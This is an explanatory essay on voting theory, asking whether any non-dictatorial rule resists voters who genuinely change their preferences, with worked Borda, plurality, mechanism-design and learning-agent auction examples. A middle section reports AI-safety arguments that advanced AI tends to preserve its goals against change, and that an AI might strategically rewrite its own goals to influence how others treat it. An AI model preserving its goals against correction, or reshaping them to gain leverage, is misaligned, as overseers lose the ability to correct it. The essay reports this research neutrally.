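# Can a non-dictatorial voting rule resist voters who really change their preferences?

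## Voting rules, dictators and voters who change what they want

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the preferences of several parties into one collective decision. Elections are the familiar case, but hiring committees, shareholders' meetings and computer programs that share a budget also need such procedures. Under many of them, a voter can sometimes get a result it likes better by misreporting its preferences. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that this is more or less unavoidable, and in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it for voting without lotteries. Their theorem is about voters who lie, but a voter might instead really change what it wants before the vote and then fill in its ballot honestly. If its new preferences are the ones a liar would have reported, it seems to get the same result without lying.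 The question is whether any non-dictatorial rule can resist this.

A *preference ranking* lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, with no ties. A *profile* is the collection of all voters' rankings. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one collective outcome. The main case is a voting rule, which takes a profile and returns a winner.

A rule is *dictatorial* if one fixed person's favourite among the possible outcomes always wins, whatever everybody else wants. A possible outcome is one that can win under some profile. For example, if a committee's charter forbids option d and lets the chair choose among the other options, the chair is a dictator even if d is the chair's favourite.

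A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by reporting preferences they do not have. Shah's lecture slides, *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, give the formal condition. Let $f$ be the rule, $\succ$ the profile of true rankings, and $\succ'$ a profile that differs from it only in the ranking of voter $i$. The rule is strategyproof if it never happens that $f(\succ') \succ_i f(\succ)$, where $x \succ_i y$ means that voter $i$ truly prefers $x$ to $y$. The condition uses the voter's true ranking to compare the outcome of lying with the outcome of telling the truth. Because it must hold for every profile, a voter has no need to guess how the others will vote. Dictatorships and rules under which the same option always wins easily meet this condition.

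### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A strategyproof voting rule must be dictatorial if it picks exactly one winner for every profile without a lottery, allows voters to hold any ranking, and has at least three outcomes that can win.

Statements of the theorem vary slightly. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh state that a rule for three or more alternatives must be dictatorial, manipulable, or "imposing", which means that some alternative never wins. The version in *The Geometry of Manipulation* counts only the alternatives that can win, so it also constrains some imposing rules. For example, a rule that bars one of five candidates is imposing, so it satisfies Conitzer and Walsh's statement trivially. But the other four candidates can still win, so under the second version the rule must also be dictatorial or manipulable.

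Some non-dictatorial rules can resist lying when the conditions are relaxed. With only two outcomes, ordinary majority voting is strategyproof, because voting against one's preferred option can only help the other. Other such rules exist if voters' rankings can only take certain forms, or if the rule may use a lottery.

Shah outlines a short proof for two voters. Strategyproofness implies a kind of monotonicity. If a wins, and the rankings then change so that on each ballot a still beats everything it beat before, a still wins. If we also assume that every option can win, then an option never wins when both voters prefer the same alternative to it. Now let voter 1 rank a first and b second, and let voter 2 rank b first and a second. The winner must be a or b; say it is a. Let voter 2 move a to the bottom of its ballot. The winner is still a or b, and it cannot be b, because then voter 2 would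 have gained by submitting the new ballot while the old ranking was true. So a wins even when voter 2 ranks it last, and by monotonicity it wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. In other words, voter 1 can force a. (Had b won at the start, voter 2 could force b.) The same reasoning works for any two options x and y, so either voter 1 can force x or voter 2 can force y. But if voter 1 can force a, voter 2 cannot force any other option, since the two could then force different winners at once. Take any option b other than a, and a third option c. Either voter 1 can force b or voter 2 can force c. Voter 2 cannot force c, so voter 1 can force b, and therefore every option. This step needs a third option. For larger electorates, Demuynck (2025), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, follows a proof by Arunava Sen and treats two of the voters as a pair that always votes alike, which reduces the problem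 for n voters to the problem for n − 1.

The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one profile in which at least one voter gains by misreporting. It does not establish how often this happens, and in many elections no voter could gain this way.

The result is also broader than it looks, because Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a theorem about "game forms". A game form specifies what each player may do and which outcome follows from each combination of moves, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee each player a dominant strategy (a move that is best whatever the others do) for all the utilities the players might have. So replacing ranked ballots with ticks against names, or with several rounds of voting, does not avoid the result as long as chance plays no part.

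### A Borda election that one voter can turn

The Borda count is named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last, and the option with the most points wins. In a three-voter example from Shah's slides, voters 1 and 2 rank the options b, a, c, d, and voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. If all three report truthfully, b gets 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and a gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so b wins.

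Voter 3 would rather have a. It already ranks a first, so it cannot give a any more points, but it can take points away from b.

| Voter 3's ballot | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | b |
| a, c, b, d | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | tie of a and b |
| a, c, d, b | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | a |

Moving b down one place produces only a tie, but if b moves to the bottom, a wins 7 to 6. None of the three voters is a dictator, because voter 3's favourite loses in the first row and the favourite of voters 1 and 2 loses in the last.

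Under the Borda count and many other rules, a voter who knows the other ballots can find a useful ballot with a simple method, which Bartholdi and colleagues published in 1989 and Conitzer and Walsh describe. The voter puts the option they want to win at the top, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining option that can go there while the top option still wins. If no option can go in some place, the voter gives up. Voter 3 can't put b second, because b would then have 8 points and beat a, but can put c there. In third place b would tie with a, so unless ties go to a, voter 3 has to put d third and b last. For some rules, including the single transferable vote, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known fast method works in every case. Shah cautions that this hardness concerns the worst cases, and that for many rules fast algorithms succeed on almost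 all profiles.

Voter 3 might submit the ballot a, c, d, b for either of two reasons. In one case, it still prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and is lying. In the other, it altered itself before the election and now really does prefer c and d to b. The ballot is the same in both cases, so the points are the same, and a wins by 7 to 6. The tally does not depend on how voter 3 came by its ranking, and this is true of any rule whose only input is the voters' reported rankings.

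A ranking doesn't show how much voter 3 gains, so suppose that voter 3 originally valued a at 1, b at 0.6, c at 0.3 and d at 0. An honest vote with the original ranking leads to an outcome worth 0.6 to voter 3. The lie leads to one worth 1, a gain of 0.4. The real change in preferences produces the same gain, judged by the original values, provided that it doesn't make voter 3 worse off in other ways.

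The usual definitions of strategic voting don't cover voters who really change their preferences, because those voters still report their preferences truthfully. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) defines strategic voting as casting a vote that does not reflect one's true preferences in order to get a better result. Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" to mean strategically reporting one's preferences incorrectly. Borda reportedly told his critics that his scheme was "intended only for honest men", and voter 3 still meets that standard after the change.

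In *self-modification*, an agent really changes its own preferences and then acts on the new ones. Its *original preferences* are what it wanted when it decided whether to change, and its *changed preferences* are what it wants afterwards, and what it reports if it is honest. A rule is *modification-proof* (a working term, not a standard one) if no agent gains, judged by its original preferences, by changing them. The Borda count is not modification-proof if voter 3 can adopt the ranking a, c, d, b without any downside.

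Changing preferences to influence the result does some of the same harm as lying about them. One harm that Conitzer and Walsh attribute to misreporting is that nobody finds out how popular the losing options really were. A changed voter does less damage there, since its ballot accurately reports its current preferences. Other harms on their list would remain. Well-informed voters would still get more out of their votes than badly informed ones, and everyone would still spend effort working out which preferences are advantageous to have.

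### Why an agent would change its own goals

It may seem odd that an agent would ever want to change its goals, since it can judge the change only by the goals it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips and which considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still wants paperclips, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and the old goal is likely to lead to more.

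The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made this into a general prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody counteracts them, including a tendency to keep their utility functions intact. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, as with voter 3 above.) *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its old goal, which is worse than failing at it.

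*AI prediction case study 5* includes the objection that the prediction, in its general form, needs more assumptions than Omohundro supplied and does not fit human beings, who are certainly not maximisers of expected utility. The objection matters less for voting, because Voter 3 does not have to be an ideal maximiser. It only has to compare two winners by its present ranking and be able to change that ranking.

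Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is a physical object. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, such as keeping the value of the function stored inside it at zero for as long as possible. Storing the function might also take up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it expects never to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is the one that bears on voting. Changing the function may alter how others treat the agent. For example, an agent that changes itself to want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, and lets a possible attacker see this, may never be attacked.

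An agent can also gain by changing its preferences when it needs others to believe its promises. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can treat an AI well or badly, and the AI promises her a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, the AI has no reason to give the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would be better off even by its old goals.

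Miller and colleagues ask why an agent would change its goals when it could keep them and simply take the course of action that serves them best. They answer that the best course of action sometimes includes the change, because others respond to the goals themselves. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless you really come to want something else. They conclude that a change will usually make sense only if the agent cares how others deal with it and those others can at least partly observe its goals.

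An election fits this pattern, with the vote count in place of Alice or the villain, and the puzzle partly applies here too. If voter 3 can lie safely, it should, because it then gets a and keeps its old goals for every later decision. Really changing its preferences becomes attractive only when lying is not an option, either because voter 3 will not report falsely or because somebody checks ballots against what voters actually want. Such a check is at least imaginable for software voters. Miller and colleagues mention a program that would examine the code of AI systems and disclose only their utility functions. An election that took its ballots from a program like that would prevent voters from lying but would still count the new preferences of a voter who had really changed.

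Wireheading is different from all of this, although it too can look like an agent tampering with its goals. The word comes from experiments in which rats refused food and sex to keep pressing a button that stimulated their pleasure centres through wires. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot with an internal register of games won. If its goal is to maximise the number in the register, it can stop playing chess and raise the number directly, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. Miller and colleagues conclude that a wireheading agent still has its original goal, and that its builders were wrong about what that goal was.

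Suppose voter 3 likewise made itself easy to satisfy by coming to prefer the likely winner. Its ranking would become b, a, c, d, and b would win by 9 to 6. The changed voter would be content because it got its first choice. By its original numbers, the result would still be worth 0.6, the same as if it had kept its preferences and voted honestly.

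## The argument that a real change works like a lie the voter is bound to

Voter 3 could change the result of the Borda election either by lying or by really changing their preferences, and the points were the same in both cases. That reasoning extends to every voting rule and every change of ranking, as long as a few assumptions hold. The argument below is derived from the standard definitions and is not a published theorem.

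### One game under two descriptions

We can split an election into a changing stage and a voting stage. In the changing stage, each voter $i$ starts with a ranking $\succ_i$ and adopts a ranking $\succ'_i$, possibly the same one. In the voting stage, all voters honestly report their adopted rankings, and the rule $f$ picks the winner $f(\succ')$. Voter $i$ judges that winner by $\succ_i$, because that was its ranking when it decided whether to change.

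In an ordinary election, voters can lie. Voter $i$ has the true ranking $\succ_i$ and submits a ballot $\succ'_i$, which may equal $\succ_i$. The winner is $f(\succ')$, and voter $i$ judges it by $\succ_i$.

In game theory, a game consists of the players, the moves available to each, the outcome of every combination of moves, and the players' preferences over those outcomes. The changing stage and the ordinary election share all of these, so they are the same game. Adopting a ranking in the changing stage corresponds to writing that ranking down in the election, and keeping one's preferences corresponds to voting honestly. A voter can therefore gain by changing preferences exactly when they could gain by lying, so a rule is modification-proof if and only if it is strategyproof.

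The argument holds even if the other voters have changed too. Suppose they have, and voter $i$ keeps its original ranking. The ballots are then the ones honest voters would cast if these had always been their true rankings. Under a strategyproof rule, no voter can gain by lying at any profile, so voter $i$ cannot gain by lying at this one.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that, under its conditions, a modification-proof rule must be dictatorial. As with lying, any non-dictatorial rule that meets those conditions lets some voter gain by changing their preferences in at least one profile, though not necessarily in every profile.

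### What the derivation assumes

Besides the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem itself, the argument uses five assumptions:

- Changing is free. Apart from its effect on who wins, a change costs the voter nothing by its original preferences.
- A voter can adopt any ranking whatever.
- Nobody can use a record of the original rankings. Officials count the changed rankings because they have nothing else to count, and the other voters do not treat anyone differently for having changed.
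- The original preferences decide whether the voter has gained.
- The voting stage really ends in $f(\succ')$, the outcome that the rule prescribes for the changed rankings.

Relaxing the first two assumptions can only add to the set of modification-proof rules. If changes are hard to make or some rankings are out of reach, a strategyproof rule is still modification-proof, because no change would have helped the voter anyway. Some manipulable rules may also become modification-proof, if every profitable lie corresponds to a change that is impossible or too hard to be worth making. A non-dictatorial rule that resists real changes would have to be one of these, or apply in a setting where one of the other assumptions fails.

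### Procedures other than ranked ballots

Elections need not consist of handing in a ranking, and the theorem on game forms by Gibbard covers other procedures too. The step from a game form to a voting rule is useful here. As Vlek sets out in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides, let $g$ be the game form and let $\sigma_i(\succ_i)$ be the strategy that player $i$ uses when its ranking is $\succ_i$. Together they define a voting rule:

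$$v(\succ_1, \ldots, \succ_n) = g(\sigma_1(\succ_1), \ldots, \sigma_n(\succ_n))$$

If the strategies are dominant, $v$ is strategyproof. A voter who reports a false ranking to $v$ is in effect playing the strategy in $g$ for someone with different preferences, which cannot beat the voter's own dominant strategy. So if at least three outcomes are possible, $v$ has a dictator, and the original game form $g$ must have given that person the same power.

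Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, credit Gibbard's paper with the first statement of the *revelation principle*, which builds on this step. Anyone looking for a procedure with dominant strategies can restrict the search to procedures in which people report their preferences. Such a procedure works as if each voter gave their ranking to a proxy, who then played the best strategy for that ranking.

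Under any procedure $g$, a voter that has adopted $\succ'_i$ will go on to play $\sigma_i(\succ'_i)$, and the outcome will be $v(\succ')$. Choosing which ranking to adopt is therefore the same game as choosing which ranking to report to $v$. This holds even if the strategies are not dominant, as long as play in the voting stage settles on one outcome for each profile of changed rankings. If $v$ has at least three possible winners and no dictator, some voter can gain by changing its ranking at some profile.

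### Lie detectors and consciences

If preferences were fixed, a perfect lie detector would protect every voting rule, including the Borda count, from strategic voting. It would not help if voters could change their preferences, because a voter willing to adopt the preferences on a liar's ballot could cast that ballot honestly.

A strong aversion to lying has the same weakness. Voter 3's lie in the Borda election was worth 0.4 to it. If lying also caused it 0.5 in discomfort, it would vote honestly and accept b. But it could still change its real ranking to a, c, d, b, report that honestly, and gain the 0.4 without lying. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, remark in a footnote that a very strong preference for telling the truth might make the whole theory of mechanism design redundant, but that is so only if voters' real preferences stay fixed.

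A dislike of lying concerns only what people report. A person with such a conscience might find it just as distasteful to deliberately change their own wishes for an election, but that would be a separate reason not to change them.

Dutta and Sen study a much weaker commitment to honesty. They call a person *partially honest* if that person strictly prefers the truth whenever a lie would not bring a better outcome. With only this much honesty, voter 3 would still lie in the Borda election, because the lie brings a better outcome, a. Partial honesty starts to matter in procedures where voters also report on each other.

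### Voters who know each other's preferences

Strategyproofness requires that an honest ballot be a voter's best choice whatever the others do. Economists often use a weaker requirement based on *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's move is a best reply to the moves the others actually make. A procedure *implements* a rule in Nash equilibrium if, for every profile of true rankings, its equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes the rule prescribes. The players know one another's rankings, but the designer of the procedure does not.

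Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives an example in which an energy authority must choose gas, oil, coal or nuclear power for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 they care mostly about the present. Alice then ranks the options gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In state 2 they care more about the future, and the rankings become nuclear, gas, coal, oil for Alice and oil, gas, coal, nuclear for Bob. The authority wants each consumer to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but it does not know the state. Asking is no use. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she will always claim that it is state 2, and Bob will always claim the opposite. Maskin has them play this game instead:

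| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply to left is top, so they get oil. In state 2, bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is right, so they get gas. The authority reaches its goal without learning the state.

In this game, neither Alice nor Bob could do better by first changing their preferences, at least if they do not randomise. In state 1, for example, Alice wants gas, but Bob goes left regardless, where she can get only oil or nuclear power. An example where somebody does gain is a little harder to construct, because it depends on which rules can be implemented at all.

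Maskin proved that a rule must be *monotonic* to be implementable in Nash equilibrium. Monotonicity, the condition from Shah's proof, means that a winner keeps winning unless somebody moves it below an option they used to rank lower. With three or more people, monotonicity is also sufficient if the rule satisfies *no veto power*, meaning it selects any option that all of them, or all but one, rank first. Maskin's proof circulated from 1977 and appeared in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999).

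This doesn't help much for ordinary voting. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a monotonic rule must be dictatorial if voters can hold any strict ranking, the rule always picks a single winner, and at least three options can win. Rules that return a set of acceptable options can be monotonic without being dictatorial, but somebody still has to choose from the set.

Economies offer more scope for rules that can deal with lies but not with real changes in preference. Under the Lindahl rule, each person pays a personal price for a public good such as a park, depending on how much they value it. The rule is not strategyproof, and the economist Paul Samuelson complained in 1954 that people would pretend to care less than they do. But with a slight modification and at least three people, the rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, because the neighbours know who is pretending. They cannot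 counter someone who really has lost interest in the park. That person pays less and may well be better off, judged by their old preferences.

Dutta and Sen showed that if there are at least three voters and at least one is partially honest, every rule that satisfies no veto power can be implemented, including single-winner rules that aren't monotonic. The designer needn't know which voter is partially honest. In their procedure, each voter announces a profile of everyone's rankings, an option and a whole number. If all the voters, or all but one, announce the same profile together with the option that the rule prescribes for it, that option wins. Otherwise the voter who announced the highest number gets the option they named, with ties going to whoever comes first on a fixed list.

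The Borda election from before does not qualify. Once voter 3 has changed, b is the favourite of two voters out of three and still loses to a, which violates no veto power. Plurality voting among three voters does qualify, and Conitzer and Walsh have a suitable example. Each voter gives one point to their favourite, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Call the voters Ada, Ben and Cleo, and let their rankings be:

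| Voter | Original ranking | Ranking after Cleo's change |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Ben | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| Cleo | c, b, a | b, c, a |
| Plurality winner | a (after a three-way tie) | b |

In a simple plurality vote, Cleo does better by lying. If she votes honestly, there is a tie, and a, her last choice, wins it. If she votes for b, then b wins. The rule is also not monotonic, because a stops winning when Cleo moves b to the top of her ranking, even though a was already last and so does not fall below anything new.

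Now let the three use Dutta and Sen's procedure with their original rankings, and suppose that Ben is the partially honest one.

If all three announce the true profile and option a, then a wins, and nobody can change that alone. For example, if Cleo announces a false profile in which she ranks b first, a still wins because Ada and Ben still agree with each other.

Suppose all three instead agree on a false profile, such as the one in which Cleo ranks b first, so that b wins. Ben would like that result, but if he alone switches to the true profile, the other two still agree and b still wins. He loses nothing by telling the truth, so he will do so. The false agreement is therefore not an equilibrium.

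If the announcements do not all match, at least two of the voters can each break up any remaining agreement, announce a higher number than anyone else, and name the winner. Each will do so unless the winner is already their favourite. Ada, Ben and Cleo have three different favourites, so no such situation is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium outcome is a, and Cleo cannot get anything else by lying.

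Now suppose that before the vote Cleo really comes to prefer b to c, and the others know it. The true profile is now the one in the right-hand column of the table, and plurality voting prescribes b for it. If everyone announces this profile and option b, b wins, and again nobody can change the result alone. For example, b still wins if only Ada announces Cleo's old ranking. Agreement on a false profile fails for the same reason as before. If the announcements do not match, only an option that two voters rank first can be an equilibrium outcome, and that option is b. So b is the only equilibrium outcome. Cleo preferred b to a in her original ranking, so by that ranking she gains from really changing her preferences, though she could not gain by lying about them.

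The other two voters cannot undo this by changing their own preferences. Ben's favourite, b, is already winning, and b keeps two of the three votes whatever Ada comes to want.

Lying failed because Ada and Ben knew Cleo's real ranking and reported it. They report her real ranking again after it changes, and now this works in her favour. But they have to know about the change. If they believed that she still ranked c first, they would go on announcing the old profile, and a would win. She also depends on the procedure being about current rankings. Voters who remembered her old ranking could in principle report that instead, but the assumption about records rules this out.

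The point does not depend on the details of this procedure. It is hardly practical, and Maskin and Sjostrom say that nobody intends such mechanisms to be realistic. Their survey covers many others, based on stricter notions of equilibrium or on voting in several rounds, which implement still more rules. All of them aim to produce the outcome that a rule prescribes for the true rankings. A voter that changes its own preferences changes the true rankings, so if the rule is not strategyproof, the procedure has the same weakness. This also applies to the strongest result in Dutta and Sen, which shows that if everybody is partially honest and preferences are "separable", as in classical models of exchange, then any rule that prescribes a single outcome has a procedure in which announcing the truth is strictly dominant.

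Partial honesty may not rescue non-dictatorial rules if voters are honest about fewer people's rankings. In Dutta and Sen's model, the honest voter minds misreporting anybody's ranking. *Treading a Fine Line* considers people who mind only misreporting the rankings of a subgroup that includes themselves. It finds a further necessary condition, which is equivalent to Maskin's monotonicity if voters' rankings can vary independently. For single-winner voting with unrestricted rankings, that would again leave only dictatorships, and Cleo would have no implemented plurality rule to exploit.

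### Voters who can still lie

If nothing prevents lying, a voter gains nothing by really changing its preferences instead of lying about them, and a liar has the advantage of keeping its old goals. If option a withdrew on the morning of the Borda election, a lying voter 3 could go back to supporting b, but a changed voter 3 would really prefer c to b. In that sense the changed voter is bound to its lie, and this is a drawback unless a detector, a conscience or well-informed neighbours have already made lying useless.

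The derivation assumes that voters report their new preferences honestly, but under a manipulable rule those preferences may give a voter new reasons to lie. Suppose a voter wants x to win and adopts a ranking that makes x win if reported honestly. If that ranking puts y above x, the voter may then misreport it to make y win instead.

A careful voter can usually prevent this by coming to rank x first. Under the Borda count and plurality voting, moving x up a ballot never makes x lose, so the honest ballot still elects x, and a voter who gets its new favourite has no reason to lie. Voter 3 and Cleo both changed in this way. Under some other rules, raising an option can make it lose, so a voter may have to choose between a ranking that elects x when reported honestly and one that gives the voter no reason to lie.

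The other voters may also be lying, in which case the winner is whatever the misreported rankings produce rather than $f(\succ')$. The argument then applies to the rule $v$, which maps the voters' true rankings to the final result, rather than to the official rule $f$. The two rules can differ substantially, even when honesty is supposed to be every voter's best strategy.

### Agents that have to learn how to play

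A strategyproof rule is also modification-proof, which is the reassuring half of the equivalence. But this requires the agents who act in the voting stage to find their dominant strategies, and real software often learns by trial and error. Conitzer and Walsh mention a related criticism of the revelation principle, that it assumes agents have unlimited computing power.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who let such software act for them. Each user has a true type, such as a production cost or the value of an item, and declares a type, truthfully or not, to their own software agent. The agents then play a game against each other many times, each trying to do well by the type it was given, and the users judge the average result by their true types. The user corresponds to the original voter in the two-stage model, and the software corresponds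 to the changed voter. Nobody lies to the other side, because the software sincerely pursues what its user declared.

The agents in these studies are *regret-minimising*, meaning that in the long run each earns on average at least about as much as it would have earned by always playing the best single move in hindsight. In one example, two firms decide how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents this true cost, each agent settles on an output of 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the first firm earns 1/32 at its true cost. The rival can also understate its cost, and in the equilibrium of the users' game both firms declare 2/5. Each then produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50, less than if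 both had been truthful.

Here the truthful firms had no dominant strategy, so the result fits the equivalence. Auctions are more surprising. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, not what they pay. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so an honest bid never earns a profit, and people who bid for themselves have reason to bid less than their true value.

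In a companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan ran both kinds of auction with software agents as bidders and analysed them mathematically. Most of the agents used the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gives every possible bid a weight, increases the weights of bids that would have earned more in past rounds, and picks the next bid at random in proportion to the weights. No agent could bid more than the value its user had declared.

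With declared values of 1 and 0.5 in the second-price auction, the high agent soon won every time, as it should, but it paid only about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would have paid under truthful bidding. The high agent quickly learned to bid above 0.5, and from then on the low agent earned nothing whatever it bid. The low agent therefore never learned that 0.5 was its best bid, and it kept bidding across the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

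This gives users a reason to misinform their own agents. Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to a user whose rival truthfully declares 0.5. The user's agent practically always loses if the user is truthful, but if the user declares 1, it practically always wins and pays about 0.27, a gain of roughly 0.13 per auction. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, the user gained once the declared value was far enough above 0.5, and the gain grew as the declared value rose.

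In the first-price auction, Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse. They proved this for a broad class of learning algorithms that rarely choose bids that have done badly on average so far. If the bidding settles into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher declared value nearly always wins and pays approximately the lower declared value. A second-price auction with truthful bidders has the same outcome, so users do best to tell their agents the truth, apart from a loss that vanishes in the long run. The proof assumes that the bidding settles, but the simulations suggest that the result holds for multiplicative-weights agents without this assumption.

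| Auction | Users bid for themselves | Users instruct learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Honest bids are always best | Exaggerating to one's agent can pay |
| First-price | Bidding below one's value pays | Honest instructions are best, if bidding settles down |

Neither result contradicts the derivation, which concerns the link between the preferences that agents act on and the outcomes that follow. With learning agents, the first-price auction becomes close to strategyproof and the second-price auction becomes manipulable. The second-price auction is vulnerable because a dominant strategy only has to do *at least* as well as the alternatives, and for a bidder who is bound to lose, every bid does equally well. Many voters are in the same position. In a majority vote between two options, no single ballot changes the outcome when one side is far ahead, so an agent that learned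 only from results would have no reason to start voting for the option it prefers.

These experiments involved few bidders and fixed values. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the auctioneer's losses to be smaller in practice, where there are many advertisers with varying values, but they doubt that the losses are negligible. They cite evidence from large advertising auctions that bids are consistent with regret-minimising learning. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) also takes it as established that such agents do not reach the truthful equilibrium of the second-price auction. It adds that the bidder with the highest value can teach the other agents to bid zero by making small payments to them.

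The first-price auction loses its advantage when there is more than one thing to sell. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one of which attracted twice as many clicks as the other, with two users who valued a click equally. In equilibrium, one user declared the highest possible value and the other declared about 0.54 of the true value. The auctioneer received 11% of the total gains, compared with 31% when both users were truthful, and the users kept the rest.

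How the agents learn matters as much as the auction format. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their second-price result with earlier work by Feng and colleagues, in which all the agents first bid at random for a long period. An agent with the lower value then wins often enough to learn what each bid is worth. It learns to bid its declared value, the price rises to the theoretically predicted level, and a user who exaggerates to win an item worth 0.4 has to pay 0.5 for it.

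## Rules that use lotteries, intensities or bargaining

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rules that have at least three possible winners and don't use chance. Outside those limits, some non-dictatorial rules are modification-proof even if voters can change their preferences freely and in secret.

Majority voting between two options is the simplest of these rules, and it is strategyproof, but somebody has to pick the two options. If the voters pick them in an earlier round from a longer list, the whole procedure has three or more possible winners, and the theorem applies to it again.

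*Random dictatorship* works with any number of options. It draws one voter by lot and chooses that voter's favourite option. Voters may have unequal chances of being drawn, but the chances can't depend on anybody's preferences. A voter who has changed their favourite gets something they originally liked less if they are drawn, and the change makes no difference if they aren't. The rule counts as non-dictatorial here because no fixed person always gets their way, although a single person still decides each outcome.

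### What Gibbard proved about lotteries

When a rule uses chance, voters must compare lotteries, not just winners. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, assumed that they do so by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of their utilities for the options. A *decision scheme* turns the voters' rankings into a probability for each option. It is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities lie behind their true ranking.

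Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of *unilateral* and *duple* schemes. A unilateral scheme depends on only one voter's ballot. A duple scheme lets only two options win, and the ballots don't affect which two. The mixture works as if a lottery picked one of these schemes to apply to the ballots. Random dictatorship is a mixture of unilateral schemes. Another of Gibbard's examples picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

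In the Borda election, voters 1 and 2 ranked the options b, a, c, d, and voter 3 ranked them a, b, c, d. Under these two schemes, the options would have the following chances:

| Scheme | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, equal chances | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

If voter 3 adopts the ranking a, c, d, b, which made a win the Borda election, every number in the table stays the same. The random pair rule has a different flaw. With the original rankings, there is a one-in-six chance of drawing c and d from the hat, and c then wins even though all three voters prefer both a and b to it.

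The proof begins with a voter who swaps two neighbouring options on a ballot. In a strategyproof scheme, the swap can move probability only between those two options, and only towards the one that moves up. This is because, if a voter could raise the total probability of the options above some point on the ballot by reordering them, a voter who values all of those options at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0 would gain by misreporting their order. The Borda count violates this condition. In the Borda example, Voter 3's last step was to swap b and d, which benefited a.

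Gibbard's theorem holds without modification when voters really change their preferences, because lying and changing are equivalent for lotteries as well as for single winners. The result is the same whether voters change before or after the draw, because each component scheme in a strategyproof mixture is itself strategyproof. A voter who knows which scheme will decide therefore still has nothing to gain.

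Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result beyond ranked ballots to any procedure with finitely many players, alternatives and strategies. Suppose such a procedure gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their utilities. If the players keep to a set of strategies that includes these dominant ones, the procedure is again a mixture of procedures in each of which only one player can influence the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. The result also applies to real changes in preferences, by the same reasoning as for procedures without chance.

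### What random dictatorship gives up

A reasonable rule should never pick an option if everybody prefers some other option to it. Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with the corollary that, with at least three options, this requirement leaves only random dictatorships, including those in which the same voter is always chosen. It rules out duple schemes because everybody might prefer a third option to the two that a scheme allows. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the only random dictatorship that treats all voters equally is the one that gives them all the same chance of being chosen.

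Random dictatorship never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives an example in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but all rank the same option second. That option has no chance of winning. If every voter valued it at 0.9 and everything further down at 0.1, random dictatorship would be worth only about 0.1 to each of them, compared with 0.9 for electing the shared second choice.

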